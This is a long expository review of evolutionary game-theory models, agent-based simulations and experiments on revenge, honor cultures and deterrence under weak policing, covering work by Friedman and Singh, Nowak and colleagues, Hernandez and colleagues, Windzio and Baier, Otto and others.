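Some later experiments support the idea that anger makes threats more believable. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) trace the theory from its origins in game theory to these experiments. In one, reported in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, one player offered to split a sum of money and the other could accept the offer or reject it, which left both with nothing. Before making an offer, the first player read a threat to reject anything below a certain share and watched a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. The angry face raised offers when the demand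 was for 70 percent of the money, but the face made no difference when the demand was for half, presumably because people already believe that others will turn down less than half.

This shows that people give more to someone who looks angry, but not that angry-looking people carry out their threats more often. If an angry expression on film is enough to raise an offer, someone who can look angry at will may get the benefit of a bad temper without ever having to fight.

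Anger changes what the herder wants, but it does not make a knife wound less dangerous. Selection depends on what happens to him, so a model has to count his injuries and lost animals and leave out the satisfaction he gets from revenge.

### A theft game

Suppose each herder owns an animal worth 10, both to the herder and to a thief. If a thief takes it, a forgiving herder loses 10 and does nothing. An avenger goes after the thief, and in the fight the avenger loses another 6 and the thief loses 25. Neither herder gets the animal back, so the thief gains 10 by robbing a forgiver and loses a net 15 by robbing an avenger.

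When there are only a few avengers among many forgivers and thieves cannot tell them apart, thieves steal from everyone because they will rarely meet an avenger. An avenger loses 16 from each theft and a forgiver loses 10, so avengers do worse and revenge dies out.

Now suppose that thieves recognize a herder's type with probability *r* and leave the avengers they recognize alone. They rob an avenger only when they fail to recognize him, which happens with probability 1 − *r*, so his expected loss is 16(1 − *r*). A forgiver still loses 10, because thieves rob him whether or not they recognize him. A rare avenger therefore does better than a forgiver when 16(1 − *r*) is below 10, that is, when *r* exceeds 0.375. Revenge can spread even if thieves fail to recognize 60% of avengers.

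The threshold in general is the cost of retaliating divided by the sum of that cost and the value of what the thief took. It changes a lot with the circumstances:

| Situation | Loss from the offence | Cost of retaliating | Recognition needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen animal | 10 | 6 | above 0.375 |
| Stolen animal, and the thief's brothers strike back | 10 | 20 | above 0.667 |
| Smaller animal | 2 | 6 | above 0.75 |
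| Insult with no material loss | 0 | 6 | no level is enough |

In this simple form, recognition can explain why a man would avenge a stolen cow but not why he would fight over an insult.

A revenge norm could survive in conditions in which it could never have started, because avengers need much less recognition once they are common. If more than 40 percent of herders are avengers, a thief loses more than he gains, on average, by robbing a stranger, so he robs only the herders he knows to be forgiving. If *r* is 0.2 and half of the herders are avengers, avengers lose nothing and forgivers lose an average of 2. The same *r* would have wiped out avengers when they were rare, because they would have lost 12.8 while forgivers lost 10.

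All of this assumes that thieves can learn herders' reputations without effort. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, Berger and De Silva found that deterrence is not evolutionarily stable if learning reputations takes even a little effort. The theft game suggests why. If nearly every herder is an avenger, a thief has little reason to ask around for the rare forgiver, so he gives up stealing and stops asking. Forgivers are then as safe as avengers and can multiply until theft is worthwhile again. In a village, gossip may be so easy to hear that this hardly matters, but the objection is more serious where thieves come from far away.

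### Why forgivers do better behind other people's revenge

The economists Daniel Friedman and Nirvikar Singh were mainly interested in encounters with strangers. In *Negative Reciprocity* (2003), they argue that a person meeting someone from another group cannot show how vengeful he is, because others can easily imitate the outward signs. He also cannot build a personal reputation, because he meets too many outsiders, and each of them too rarely. In the theft game, this amounts to setting *r* at zero.

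Suppose again that half of the herders are avengers. Thieves expect to lose 2.5 from each theft, so they normally stay home. But eventually a drunk, desperate or badly informed thief will steal anyway, and his victim will lose 16 if he is an avenger but only 10 if he is a forgiver. Forgivers therefore free-ride on the avengers, a problem Robert Trivers had pointed out. The avengers' share of the herders shrinks until it falls below 40 percent. Theft then becomes worthwhile again, and avengers suffer these larger losses even more often.

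Friedman and Singh derive this free-rider problem from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players get the highest combined payoff if both cooperate, but each gets more by cheating, no matter what the other does. In their version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

In the next version of the model, a cheated cooperator can take revenge. Revenge costs the victim *v*, which measures how vengeful he is, and does *v*/*c* of harm to the cheater, where *c* is the cost of doing one unit of harm. If *v* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, the victim ends up with −2 instead of −1, and the cheater with 0 instead of 2. Cheating is then no longer always the best choice. If more than two-thirds of the population already cooperates, cooperators earn more than cheaters and take over, but below that threshold cheaters take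 over. More generally, revenge can sustain cooperation whenever *v* is larger than *c*, even between people who will never meet again.

However, selection also acts on *v*. In a population where 90 percent cooperate, a cooperator with *v* at 1 earns 0.7 on average, while one who never takes revenge earns 0.8. The gap shrinks as cheaters get rarer, but the less vengeful person earns more as long as any cheaters remain. Friedman and Singh conclude that selection should push *v* toward zero.

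Friedman and Singh consider several explanations for how a taste for revenge could survive, and find most of them unpromising. Revenge could spread if it mostly helped close relatives, but humans often deal with people who are not close kin. It could also spread if avengers gained more by looting offenders than they lost by retaliating. Frank suggested that vengeful people meet fewer cheaters because others can recognize them as vengeful, which corresponds to a high *r* in the theft game. Friedman and Singh keep the idea that reputation deters, but in their model the reputation belongs to the group.

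### Groups that punish the forgiving

In their example, a stranger on a train in India asks one of them about his family's village and last name. The stranger learns more from the answers than from the man's own account of himself, because a family name is harder to fake. Outsiders who know that a clan avenges its losses will treat all its members with care, including those who would never fight.

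This makes the free-rider problem worse unless the clan penalizes its timid members. People in a clan meet every day and know each other well, so they lose little by penalizing a man who fails to take revenge. They can deal with him less or lower his status, which affects his access to good land and desirable marriage partners. In the theft game, a clan would have to impose a loss greater than 6 on a man who let a theft pass, because he saves 6 by not fighting.

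Friedman and Singh call the combination of a norm and its penalties a meme, a unit of culture that people pass on by teaching and imitation. They assume that three things change at different speeds. Individuals adjust how vengeful they are within weeks or months. Norms change over years or decades, as more successful groups grow, conquer others or attract imitators. The inborn capacity for anger changes over generations.

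The penalty for falling short of the norm is proportional to the square of the shortfall, divided by 2*a*, where a small *a* means strict enforcement. A man therefore takes revenge until the loss from a little more would equal the status it saved him, which happens exactly *a* below the norm. If the code requires a man to give up 1.5 to take revenge and *a* is 0.5, everyone gives up 1. The model therefore predicts that people take less revenge than their codes of honor require. This fits Gould's finding that Corsican murders rarely led to revenge, although a shortfall that large suggests very loose enforcement.

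Groups whose norms produce a better level of revenge then outgrow the rest, which is supposed to push behavior toward the level that is best for the group. To find that level, the paper assumes that the share of outsiders who cheat is e^(−*v*/*b*), where *v* is now the group's average and a higher *b* means a more hostile environment. It sets the slope of the group's payoff to zero and mistakenly treats the result, *b* − 2, as the optimum, when the payoff is lowest at that point. If *b* is 3, the supposed optimum is a *v* of 1, where the expected loss per encounter is 2.15, compared with 2.00 if nobody takes revenge and 1.84 if *v* is 3. With this curve, a group can always gain by becoming more vengeful if it can go far enough.

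The problem can be fixed by assuming that some outsiders will cheat no matter how harsh the revenge. Extra revenge then eventually harms a group more than it helps, and an intermediate level can be best. The argument about status penalties doesn't depend on the curve. But the paper's claim that norms should become harsher in more hostile environments depends partly on the faulty formula and would need a new derivation.

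The solution also relies heavily on competition between groups, which biologists have long argued about, and on members who reliably look down on a coward. The second assumption seems reasonable, since gossip takes almost no effort and, in a contest for status, one man's disgrace raises everyone else. Friedman and Singh raise and concede the objection that a model of this type is too powerful, because a group that can penalize its members could sustain almost any behavior. They use anthropology to decide which behavior to expect.

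The model fits the Turkana, who rely on a collective reputation against Pokot raiders, better than the Sarakatsani, for whom the individual version of the theft game is probably more accurate. The paper's own example of such a norm is *izzat*, the honor code of the Jats, a people of northern India whose ancestors were herders from Central Asia. It requires equality in gifts and revenge, and applies to insults as well as property damage.

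### Why a reputation is worth a fight over nothing

In the theft game, a herder is born an avenger or a forgiver, and thieves either recognize him or don't. In real life, people learn about him from what he does, so each fight affects how the next opponent treats him, which can lead a calm, calculating man to act like an angry one.

Thrasher and Handfield (2018), in *Honor and Violence*, explain honor with a model that the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson published in 1982 to show why a firm would start a ruinous price war to keep out a competitor. An incumbent faces a series of challengers. Most incumbents are weak, meaning fighting hurts them more than giving way. A few are tough and prefer to fight, and challengers can't see which type they face. If a weak incumbent gives way once, everybody knows it is weak, and it can expect a challenge at every later opportunity. It therefore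 fights like a tough one until few challenges remain.

This complements Hirshleifer and Frank's argument. A few men with uncontrollable tempers are enough to make it worthwhile for many others to imitate them. Without those few, the imitation would collapse, because everyone would know that the last challenge would go unanswered, so the second to last would too, and so on back to the first.

Thrasher and Handfield use the model to explain some puzzling features of honor. If having honor just means not having shown weakness yet, it makes sense that men can easily lose it and rarely win it back. The model may also explain why families in a feud take turns attacking. After each killing, only one family has a damaged reputation to repair, so only that family has a reason to strike. In a war over land, both sides have a reason to attack at the same time.

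The theft game lets us calculate what a reputation is worth. Once a thief has taken the animal, a herder who takes revenge loses 6 and recovers nothing, so the only benefit is preventing later thefts, each of which would lose him 10. Suppose he will have ten more encounters with possible thieves, and a fight that people hear about lowers the chance of theft in each encounter by ten percentage points. The fight then saves him 10 on average, which is more than the 6 he loses by fighting. If he is about to move away and expects only three more encounters, it saves him only 3 on average, which is too little to justify the fight.

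This calculation does not depend on the size of the original loss. A herder who would fight over a cow to protect his reputation should also fight over a goat or an insult, if onlookers would draw the same conclusion about him.

In *Reputation and the evolution of conflict* (2003), the anthropologist Richard McElreath modeled a whole population, starting from the hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith had used to study fighting among animals. Two rivals want the same prize. A hawk fights for it, and a dove backs down if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, they fight and the loser is harmed. Two doves settle the matter peacefully, each with an equal chance of getting the prize. If the harm from losing a fight outweighs the value of the prize, neither type can take over, because each does better than the other when it is rare.

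McElreath added a strategy in which people consider an opponent's reputation before choosing whether to fight. It does well when the prize is large relative to the harm from losing a fight, when communities are stable and when people know each other's reputations fairly well. Where it spreads, people can fight less even though they are more willing to fight, because opponents avoid those known to be willing.

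A fight over an insult can meet the condition about the prize, even though the insult takes nothing from the man directly, because he is fighting for his reputation. For a herder, that can be worth as much as the herd. The other two conditions hold in small towns more than in big cities, which fits the pattern of homicide in the American South.

People may learn more about a man from a fight over something trivial than from one over something valuable. Any sensible man might fight for his last ten sheep, but a man who fights over a shove or a joke shows that he will fight even when the prize isn't worth it. Thrasher and Handfield cite Diego Gambetta's account of prisons, where inmates test newcomers with small violations or assaults to sort those who will defend themselves from those who will be victims.

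But winning a reputation can also do a fighter more harm than good. *All-in Fighting*, by Barbieri and Serena, models rivals who fight a series of battles, each of whom may be a calculating player or someone who always fights at full force. Calculating players fight at full force early on to look like the other kind, but they come out ahead only if they end up as the only player with that reputation. So if every man in a valley successfully defends his honor, they may all have been injured without any of them gaining an advantage.

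### Whether an audience makes things worse

In McElreath's model, reputations can reduce fighting. Two years earlier, the biologist Rufus Johnstone had found that they increase it in a closely related model. Many animals watch other animals' fights, and biologists had mostly assumed that this makes violence rarer by helping the watchers avoid dangerous opponents. Johnstone added such watchers to the hawk-dove game. A watcher backs down from an opponent that won its last contest and attacks one that lost.

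Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, restate Johnstone's rules and the formulas for how many animals end up with each strategy. Working through them gives the share of contests in which both sides fight:

| Prize as a share of the cost of losing a fight | Fights without watchers | Fights with watchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% |
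| 50% | 25% | 44% |
| 80% | 64% | 78% |

Fighting increases in every case, and proportionally most where losing a fight is most harmful. The watchers replace doves while the hawks' share of the population stays the same, so a larger share of hawks can't explain the increase. In the middle row, a population of half hawks and half doves becomes 50 percent hawks, 40 percent watchers and 10 percent doves. The watchers avoid recent winners but attack recent losers, and some of those losers are hawks or other watchers who fight back. If the prize is worth 10 and losing a fight subtracts 20, the average payoff per contest falls from 2.5 to about 0.6.

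Johnstone, quoted in Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, explains that a win makes the next opponent less likely to attack. When others are watching, the reputation from winning "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource". An animal therefore fights for the next few prizes as well as the current one.

Watching helps the watchers avoid some fights. In the middle row, animals attack 70 percent of the time, and both attack in 44 percent of contests. If they attacked at the same rate but at random, both would attack in 49 percent. But the watchers avoid too few fights to make up for the extra aggression.

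The result depends on some strong assumptions. All the animals are equally strong, so winning one fight doesn't help predict who would win the next. They never meet the same opponent twice, and watchers know only the result of an opponent's latest contest, so a dove that wins a peaceful contest with another dove gets the same reputation as a hawk that has just won a fight. Baker and colleagues let relatives meet more often than by chance and found that watching could then reduce fighting, but only in a narrow range of cases in which fights did little harm and watchers made many mistakes. If nearly all encounters are between close relatives, only doves remain and fighting stops.

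The most important assumption is that the animals are equally strong. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt let them differ in fighting ability and found that watching reduced aggressive encounters. Because stronger animals then win more often, a win is evidence of strength, and a weak animal that has seen another win a fight has good reason to stay away from it.

Evidence from people supports this. *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?* describes experiments in which credible information about fighting ability reduced conflict. It also discusses an earlier experiment by Wojtek Przepiorka and colleagues, in which people repeatedly played a version of the hawk-dove game. Credible reputations eventually reduced conflict, and the players settled into a hierarchy.

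So an audience should reduce fighting when it learns from a fight who is stronger, and increase fighting when it learns only who was willing or lucky. Honor is probably closer to the second case. A man with a knife or a gun can kill a much bigger man, so his strength matters less than his willingness to use the weapon, and he can always choose to look more willing. Strength still matters where it depends on how many brothers a man has, as in Montenegro, because everyone can count his brothers without a fight.

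### A world without courts

In all of these models, taking revenge harms the avenger, and he can make up the loss only if other people later treat him or his group differently. When nobody can tell which person or clan took revenge, selection in the models favors people who let a thief go.

The models also mostly leave out feuds. Hirshleifer's thief and the cheater in Friedman and Singh's game both accept their punishment, and neither has relatives who retaliate later. One round of counter-revenge can raise the recognition that an avenger needs from 0.375 to 0.667, as the second row of the theft game's thresholds shows, and a feud can last many rounds. The models also lack blood money, go-betweens and the option of moving one's herd elsewhere, all of which ethnographers found people using.

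The biggest omission is a third party that can punish. Bystanders in the hawk-dove models can only adjust their own behavior toward the fighters. Friedman and Singh do mention courts and police, but as a way to lower *c*, the amount a victim loses by doing a given amount of harm to a cheater. It never falls to zero, because a victim still has to complain and testify. Courts in this account make it easier for victims to retaliate, whereas the theory of honor depends on courts protecting people who wouldn't have fought. If a court punishes thieves on behalf of forgivers too, thieves no longer have a reason to prefer forgivers as targets, and the avenger's temper no longer gives him an advantage.

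Friedman and Singh take the courts as given, and the other models have no courts. The models can therefore explain how revenge might survive without law enforcement, but not how reliable a court would have to be before revenge stopped being an advantage. A later simulation, *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, included the effectiveness of the authorities as a variable.

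## Honor strategies under weak policing: simulations and models since 2016

In *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* (2016), Andrzej Nowak, Michele Gelfand, Wojciech Borkowski, Dov Cohen and Ivan Hernandez simulated a society whose members could call the police, and varied how often the police came. Agents who always fought back did well when the police were unreliable and became rare once the police came more than half the time. The study is unusual in trying to quantify how reliable the police must be to make retaliation a losing strategy, though the result depends heavily on the rules of the simulation.

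### Four answers to a challenge

The program places 10,000 agents on a 100 by 100 grid. Each agent has links to its 48 nearest neighbors and, on average, to one agent somewhere else. Four strategies start with a quarter of the agents each:

- Aggressive agents challenge anyone who seems weaker than they are.
- Honor agents fight back whenever somebody challenges them, even if they expect to lose. Once in a while they start a fight themselves.
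- Rational agents fight back if they seem stronger than the challenger and give up if they seem weaker.
- Interest agents call the police. They stand for people in dignity cultures.

Every agent has a strength and a reputation. Fighting reduces an agent's strength, which recovers a little after each step, and the agent dies if its strength falls below a fixed level. Raising that level makes the environment harsher. An agent's reputation is how strong the other agents believe it to be. Agents can't see each other's actual strength, so they use reputation to decide whom to challenge and whether to fight back, but actual strength determines the odds of winning.

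| What the target does | Target's strength | Target's reputation | Challenger's strength | Challenger's reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights and wins | Medium loss | Large gain | Large loss | Loss |
| Fights and loses | Large loss | Moderate gain | Medium loss | Small gain |
| Gives up | Small loss | Loss | No change | Larger gain than from winning |
| Calls the police, who come | No change | Larger loss than from giving up | Largest loss of all | Same loss as from losing a fight |
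| Calls the police, who don't come | Large loss | Large loss | No change | Largest gain of all |

When an agent dies, a new one replaces it, usually with the strategy of one of the dead agent's contacts. A strategy therefore spreads through neighborhoods where its users outlive other agents. Rarely, the new agent gets a random strategy instead, so no strategy disappears for good.

Nowak and colleagues combined 100 levels of police effectiveness with 55 levels of harshness and ran each combination ten times, for 55,000 runs of 50,000 steps each. They ignored the first 20,000 steps of each run and averaged the rest.

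### Aggressors, avengers and free riders

When the police came more than half the time, interest and rational agents made up nearly the whole population, even in mild environments. With weaker police, honor agents survived in large numbers, including in very harsh environments, and aggressive agents survived in the same environments.

The strategies rise and fall in a cycle that these averages don't show. In one run, where police came only 5 percent of the time, a cluster of aggressive agents formed and spread over most of the grid. Small clusters of honor agents then appeared along its edges and pushed inward until few aggressors remained. Rational agents then replaced most of the honor agents, and with few agents left who would always fight back, a new cluster of aggressors began to grow.

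Rational agents probably win the last stage because they avoid fights they would lose, while honor agents accept every challenge, including the few from other honor agents. Rational agents benefit from the safety that honor agents create without bearing the same losses, much like the forgivers in Friedman and Singh's model. Free riding pushed revenge toward zero in that model, but here it brings the aggressors back, which makes retaliation worthwhile again.

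Aggressors displace rational agents, honor agents displace aggressors, and rational agents displace honor agents. This cycle seems closer to rock-paper-scissors than to Nowak and colleagues' comparison, the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of foxes and rabbits rise and fall together.

In one further test, the researchers removed the honor agents, and aggressors took over every society with weak police. In another, they kept the honor agents but froze their reputations at their starting values. Being willing to fight then didn't help an honor agent, because others couldn't learn about it. Honor agents nearly disappeared, and aggressors again took over where the police were weak.

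### Rules that favor one side

The results held when Nowak and colleagues varied many of the model's parameters. Some of its rules are still debatable because they affect who has an advantage in the first place.

In the model, calling the police hurts a victim's reputation more than giving up does, even when the police come and the attacker suffers badly. The reasoning is that someone who calls the police has shown he will never fight. People in an honor culture might agree, but many people elsewhere would respect a victim who called the police more than one who simply handed over his wallet. The rule applies an honor culture's view of calling the police to every simulated society, including those with almost no honor agents left. This puts interest agents at a disadvantage, because they attract more challenges each time they call. They do well under reliable police anyway, so the rule can't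 explain that result. Without the rule, they would probably start winning at some level of police effectiveness below 50 percent.

A target gains reputation even when it loses a fight, so an honor agent gains reputation from every challenge it survives and can end up looking much stronger than it is. In Johnstone's hawk-dove model, by contrast, watchers attack an animal that has just lost. Under that rule, a weak honor agent would attract challengers by fighting back.

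Honor agents also seldom start fights, which keeps them from weakening each other. This fits conflict data in which herding groups differ from others only after someone has attacked. But a man who treats a careless joke as a challenge has, from the joker's point of view, started a fight, so honor agents that took offense more easily would behave more like aggressors.

Finally, the simulated police punish challengers but never victims who fight back. Good policing therefore hurts honor agents only indirectly, by removing the aggressors who made their strategy useful. Real courts do punish avengers, such as Eguchi's prisoners in Maroua. If the simulated police also arrested people for taking revenge, honor agents should become rare at a lower level of police effectiveness.

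### Does a name for hitting back deter anyone?

Experiments can test claims about how people judge fighters, such as the rule about brave losers. Benard (2015), in *The value of vengefulness*, used a hawk-dove game to compare a reputation for starting fights with a reputation for retaliation. Opponents were less willing to attack someone known for retaliation, and they took that reputation as better evidence of competitive ability. This supports having honor agents respond to challenges rather than issue them. But of the two reputations, only the chance to earn one for retaliation made players more aggressive.

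Outside the laboratory, aggressive people tend to become victims of violence more often than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that aggression deters attack. Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?* (2017), suspected that weapons explain the difference from laboratory results. Players in most experiments can't make themselves more dangerous, but people in real disputes often can. Benard and colleagues retell a case from Gould's work on Corsica, in which a small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then with a knife, and the larger man disarmed him both times. The small man then borrowed a rifle, came back and shot him dead.

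In the experiments, students played 35 rounds of a hawk-dove game for a prize of 50 points. They thought they were playing each other, but a computer simulated their partners. If only one player challenged, that player took the prize. If both deferred, each got 15 points. If both challenged, the winner got 50 and the loser lost 100. Before each round, a student could buy extra power, which raised the chance of winning a fight from 50 to 75 percent against a partner who had not bought any.

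When extra power cost 75 points, students challenged peaceful partners 58 percent of the time and partners who had challenged them before 46 percent of the time. When it cost 25 points, the gap was five percentage points or less in both studies and may have been due to chance. When it cost 10 points, students challenged peaceful partners 85 percent of the time and previous challengers 70 percent of the time.

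The researchers had expected cheap power to encourage revenge, so the gap at 10 points surprised them. Their further analysis suggests that cheap power mainly made students readier to attack partners who had been peaceful. Aggressive partners benefited because the students had easier targets, and a reputation protects a herder in the theft game in the same way.

The payoffs gave students much more reason to treat the partners differently than these gaps suggest. Against a partner who is sure to defer, challenging brings 50 points and deferring brings 15. Against an equally powerful partner who is sure to challenge, deferring loses nothing, while challenging loses 25 points on average. A student who buys power can profit from such a fight only at the lowest price and only if the partner hasn't bought any, and the average gain is then 2.5 points. A student who expected partners to act as they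 had before should therefore have challenged nearly all the peaceful ones and hardly any of the others.

Deterrence was weak, perhaps because the students doubted that their partners would act as they had before, or hoped to teach them a lesson. The partners were also known for starting fights rather than for hitting back, and in Benard's earlier experiment a reputation for starting fights was the less effective of the two.

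### Honor in German classrooms

In *Honor in the Wild*, Windzio and Baier (2023) looked for deterrence in schools, where teachers can punish violence but don't see much of it. They used surveys of 26,284 pupils, mostly about 15 years old, in 1,365 classes in the German state of Lower Saxony. Pupils rated statements such as the claim that a man who won't answer insults with violence is a weakling. Sixteen percent reported that in the previous half-year they had deliberately hit or kicked another pupil, or extorted money or things from one.

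The theory comes from a 1973 simulation of animal fights by John Maynard Smith and George Price. One of its strategies, the prober, attacks now and then to test opponents and keeps attacking only those who don't hit back. In a class full of retaliators, probing should be too dangerous to be worthwhile, so believing in honor should do less to make a pupil violent.

The surveys partly support this. Pupils who agreed more with the honor statements were more violent everywhere, but the difference was smaller in classes where such beliefs were common. In classes with low average honor, pupils one standard deviation above the mean in these beliefs were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be violent than pupils one standard deviation below it. In classes with high average honor, the difference was 5.8 points.

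That modest effect did not make honor-minded classes peaceful. In the class with the strongest honor beliefs, the modeled probability of violence is 27 percent for a pupil who shares the class's average view. Deterrence would bring it back down to 16 percent only if the average honor belief were more than two and a half times as far above the mean as in that class.

The weaker effect also may not be deterrence. If probers look for easy victims, classes that mix committed retaliators with gentle pupils should be especially violent, but Windzio and Baier found no sign of this. With a full set of controls, the deterrent effect was no longer statistically significant among boys, whom the theory is mostly about. The survey didn't record who started each fight, so its data can't distinguish probing from hitting back.

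The link between honor beliefs and violence is compatible with the simulation by Nowak and colleagues, in which honor agents restrain aggressors. Both types thrive in the simulation when police are weak, so a survey of the simulated societies would also find more violence where there was more honor. The researchers had to remove the honor agents to see that they were restraining violence, and no one can run that test on a real school class.

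### Retaliators need someone to frighten

In *The Importance of Being Unearnest* (2022), Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues built a second simulation in which agents trade as well as fight. "Honorables" cooperate and punish anyone who cheats them. "Trusters" cooperate but never punish. "Exploitive egoists" cheat and retaliate. "Opportunists" cheat whenever it is safe, never retaliate, and partially cooperate with anyone who might punish them. The simulation has no police, so the researchers assumed weak enforcement and did not vary it.

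The payoffs vary between runs. As an example within the allowed range, suppose full cooperation is worth 2, a cheater gains 4 and the victim loses 4, a punishment means a loss of 5, a feud lasts two rounds, and opportunists offer half of full cooperation to people they fear.

| | Meets an honorable | Meets a truster | Meets an egoist | Meets an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honorable gets | 2 | 2 | −10 | 1 |
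| Truster gets | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 |

Retaliating against egoists makes things worse, because they retaliate in turn. Retaliation helps only against opportunists, who cheat trusters but behave tolerably toward anyone who might punish them. If the population has no opportunists, an honorable never does better than a truster.

The simulations support this. Across 1,000 runs that started with equal numbers of each type, the final population averaged 40.5 percent honorables, 32.7 percent opportunists, 19.1 percent trusters and 7.3 percent egoists. Without opportunists, honorables fell to 3.5 percent and trusters rose to nearly 79 percent. Even when opportunists started at only 1 percent of the population, honorables still ended up at about 40 percent.

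Results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation for honorables was 37 percentage points, nearly as large as their average share, and many runs eliminated one or more types entirely. Results also depended on the honorables' initial share of the population. They usually finished behind the opportunists if they began at less than about 12 percent, and overtook them when they began at around 17 to 21 percent. Hernandez and colleagues connect this to the settlement of the American South, where people from the Scottish border may have arrived in large enough numbers for the strategy to take hold. The simulation shows that such a founder effect is possible, but it cannot test whether the settlers passed the threshold.

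Honorables did slightly better when being cheated caused larger losses, as the herding argument would predict, except at the extreme, where feuds became ruinous. They did worse when punishment was harsher. In these runs, punishment always had to exceed what the cheater had gained. When the researchers dropped that requirement, strong reciprocators (their term for agents of this type outside an honor culture) rose to 49 percent when punishment was milder and to 64.5 percent when even a feud did less damage than being cheated. This suggests a practical reason why feuding peoples have rules that revenge should match the injury: avengers can survive more easily in a society that limits what they do to each other.

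The simulation also reproduces a pattern from Cohen's earlier experiments. Among Latino and white southern participants, those who most approved of violence over honor also walked the farthest to repay a favor, although most psychologists would expect vengeful people to be less cooperative. In the simulation, cooperating and retaliating start out unrelated but become correlated at 0.49, because the two most common types by the end are honorables, who do both, and opportunists, who do neither.

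Hernandez and colleagues then had 418 people play the game for money, choosing one of the strategies in each of 50 rounds against computer players. People chose the honorable strategy 26 percent of the time when opportunism was available and 15 percent of the time when it was not. The simulation had predicted a larger fall, from 41 percent to 3.5 percent. When opportunism was available, it made up half of all choices, which suggests that people avoid the risk of a feud more than the simulated agents do. Some people also kept retaliating when it no longer earned them anything, as someone with a disposition to retaliate would.

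### Honor violence that courts may not end

In these simulations, people use violence against those who attack or cheat them. Thrasher and Handfield describe such revenge as a signal that a man will fight, although they note that game theorists would call it reputation rather than signaling. They apply signaling theory in the strict sense to violence against members of one's own group, which they call purification. Their main example is the honor killing, in which a family kills a member, usually a woman, for breaking sexual rules.

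In their model, a family wants to marry off a daughter after one of her relatives has publicly broken the rules. The groom's family can't tell whether the daughter has broken them too. The marriage is worth 1 to her family if she has not. If she has, it is worth a smaller amount, *b*, because the truth may come out later and end the marriage. The family loses *c* by punishing the disgraced relative. If *c* is between *b* and 1, punishment is worthwhile only if the daughter has not broken the rules, so the groom's family can treat it as a credible signal that she hasn't.

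Suppose *b* is 0.8. A punishment that sets the family back by less than 0.8 can't show that it has nothing to hide, because families that do would inflict the same punishment. Thrasher and Handfield use this to explain why families kill instead of choosing a milder punishment. The explanation works only if the family feels the death as a heavy loss. A father who considers a disgraced daughter worthless gives up little by killing her, so the killing wouldn't reveal much about the rest of his family.

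They also put dueling in this category, following an argument by the economists Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed. European aristocrats of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries had fairly secure property, so they had little need to frighten off thieves. They may have risked death in duels to show that they could be trusted with political favors. If so, better policing would not necessarily end honor violence, because the police don't help a groom's family judge a bride or a patron judge a client. Honor killings among immigrant families in Europe and North America, where courts generally work, are consistent with this conclusion.

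### When two kinds of reputation meet

Fouka and Schläpfer (2022), in *Culture Clash*, compare societies where people know who has punished cheats with societies where people know who has cheated. In their model, strangers meet in pairs, choose whether to cooperate, and can then give up some of their own payoff to punish each other. Either kind of reputation can keep a group cooperating. People cooperate in the first kind of society because their partners need to look tough, and in the second because everyone avoids known cheats.

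When members of the two societies meet, someone from the punishing society faces no threat from a partner who doesn't punish, and his own people won't think less of him for cheating, so he cheats. The other society learns to avoid his people. Sharing information between the societies doesn't help, because each records something that the other doesn't reward. But if both societies punish, their members can cooperate, since each person has to look tough to his own people and his partner knows it.

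Fouka and Schläpfer had no direct measure of reputation systems, so they used the frequency of revenge themes in each people's folklore. Children of immigrants in Europe were more likely to report belonging to a group that suffers discrimination if their ancestral folklore had more revenge themes than the host country's. As the model predicts, there was no such pattern when the host country's folklore had more revenge themes. In Africa and Asia, a difference of one standard deviation in revenge themes was associated with a 0.25 standard deviation higher probability of armed conflict between a government and an ethnic rebel group.

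The immigration result is the better test because the comparison accounts for anything that affects all immigrants in a given host country or everyone from a given origin, and most rival explanations don't predict that discrimination would run mainly in one direction. Civil wars are very different from what the model describes, because leaders, armies and oil can matter far more than whether two strangers trust each other. The idea that two punishing societies can get along also fits poorly with the Turkana and the Pokot, whose herders continue to raid each other even though both sides expect retaliation.

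### Revenge, gossip and reciprocity

In *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (2026), Otto asks why some societies rely on revenge while others rely on gossip or the value of a continuing relationship. In the model, one person trusts another and offers a reward *r* for honesty, but the other person can get 1 by cheating instead. The victim can take revenge, which does harm *P*, and can tell a share *g* of the population what happened. People value the next round at *β* times the current one.

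The lowest reward that keeps a person honest makes a lifetime of rewards worth as much as cheating once and then dealing only with people who haven't heard about it. When people trust strangers as well as their own group, it is:

*r* = (1 − *P*)(1 − *β*) / (1 − *β*(1 − *g*))

With *β* at 0.9, the formula gives these rewards:

| | Nobody hears about the cheating | Half the population hears |
|---|---|---|
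| No revenge | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Revenge that costs the cheat 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Revenge saves the trusting person 0.40 per deal when there is no gossip, but only 0.07 when gossip reaches half the population. By this measure, revenge and gossip are substitutes. Otto also identifies an opposing effect. Gossip makes trade more profitable, which gives people more reason to protect a reputation that helps them trade. The model doesn't show which effect is larger.

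A threat of revenge works only if the victim would carry it out. In Otto's model, people's beliefs make the threat credible. In a society with honor beliefs, people conclude that a victim who lets an offence pass has no morals and will never punish anyone, so they feel free to cheat him. To avoid this, he takes revenge now, even at a loss. In a dignity culture people draw no such conclusion, so revenge gains him nothing and he doesn't take it. The model also implies that patient people will give up more for revenge, because its benefits come later. Where cooperation requires large rewards, future deals bring in less, so people should be willing to give up less to protect their honor.

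To test this, Otto read 2,552 paragraphs of ethnography and recorded whether each society approved of costly revenge for a wide range of offences. Otto measured honor beliefs, patience and reciprocity from themes in folklore. Among 128 mostly preindustrial societies, those with honor beliefs one standard deviation stronger had a probability of revenge 18 to 20 percentage points higher. Patience had a similar or slightly larger effect, and reciprocity had about the same effect in the opposite direction. Controlling for specialized judges, kinship and ecology changed these results little.

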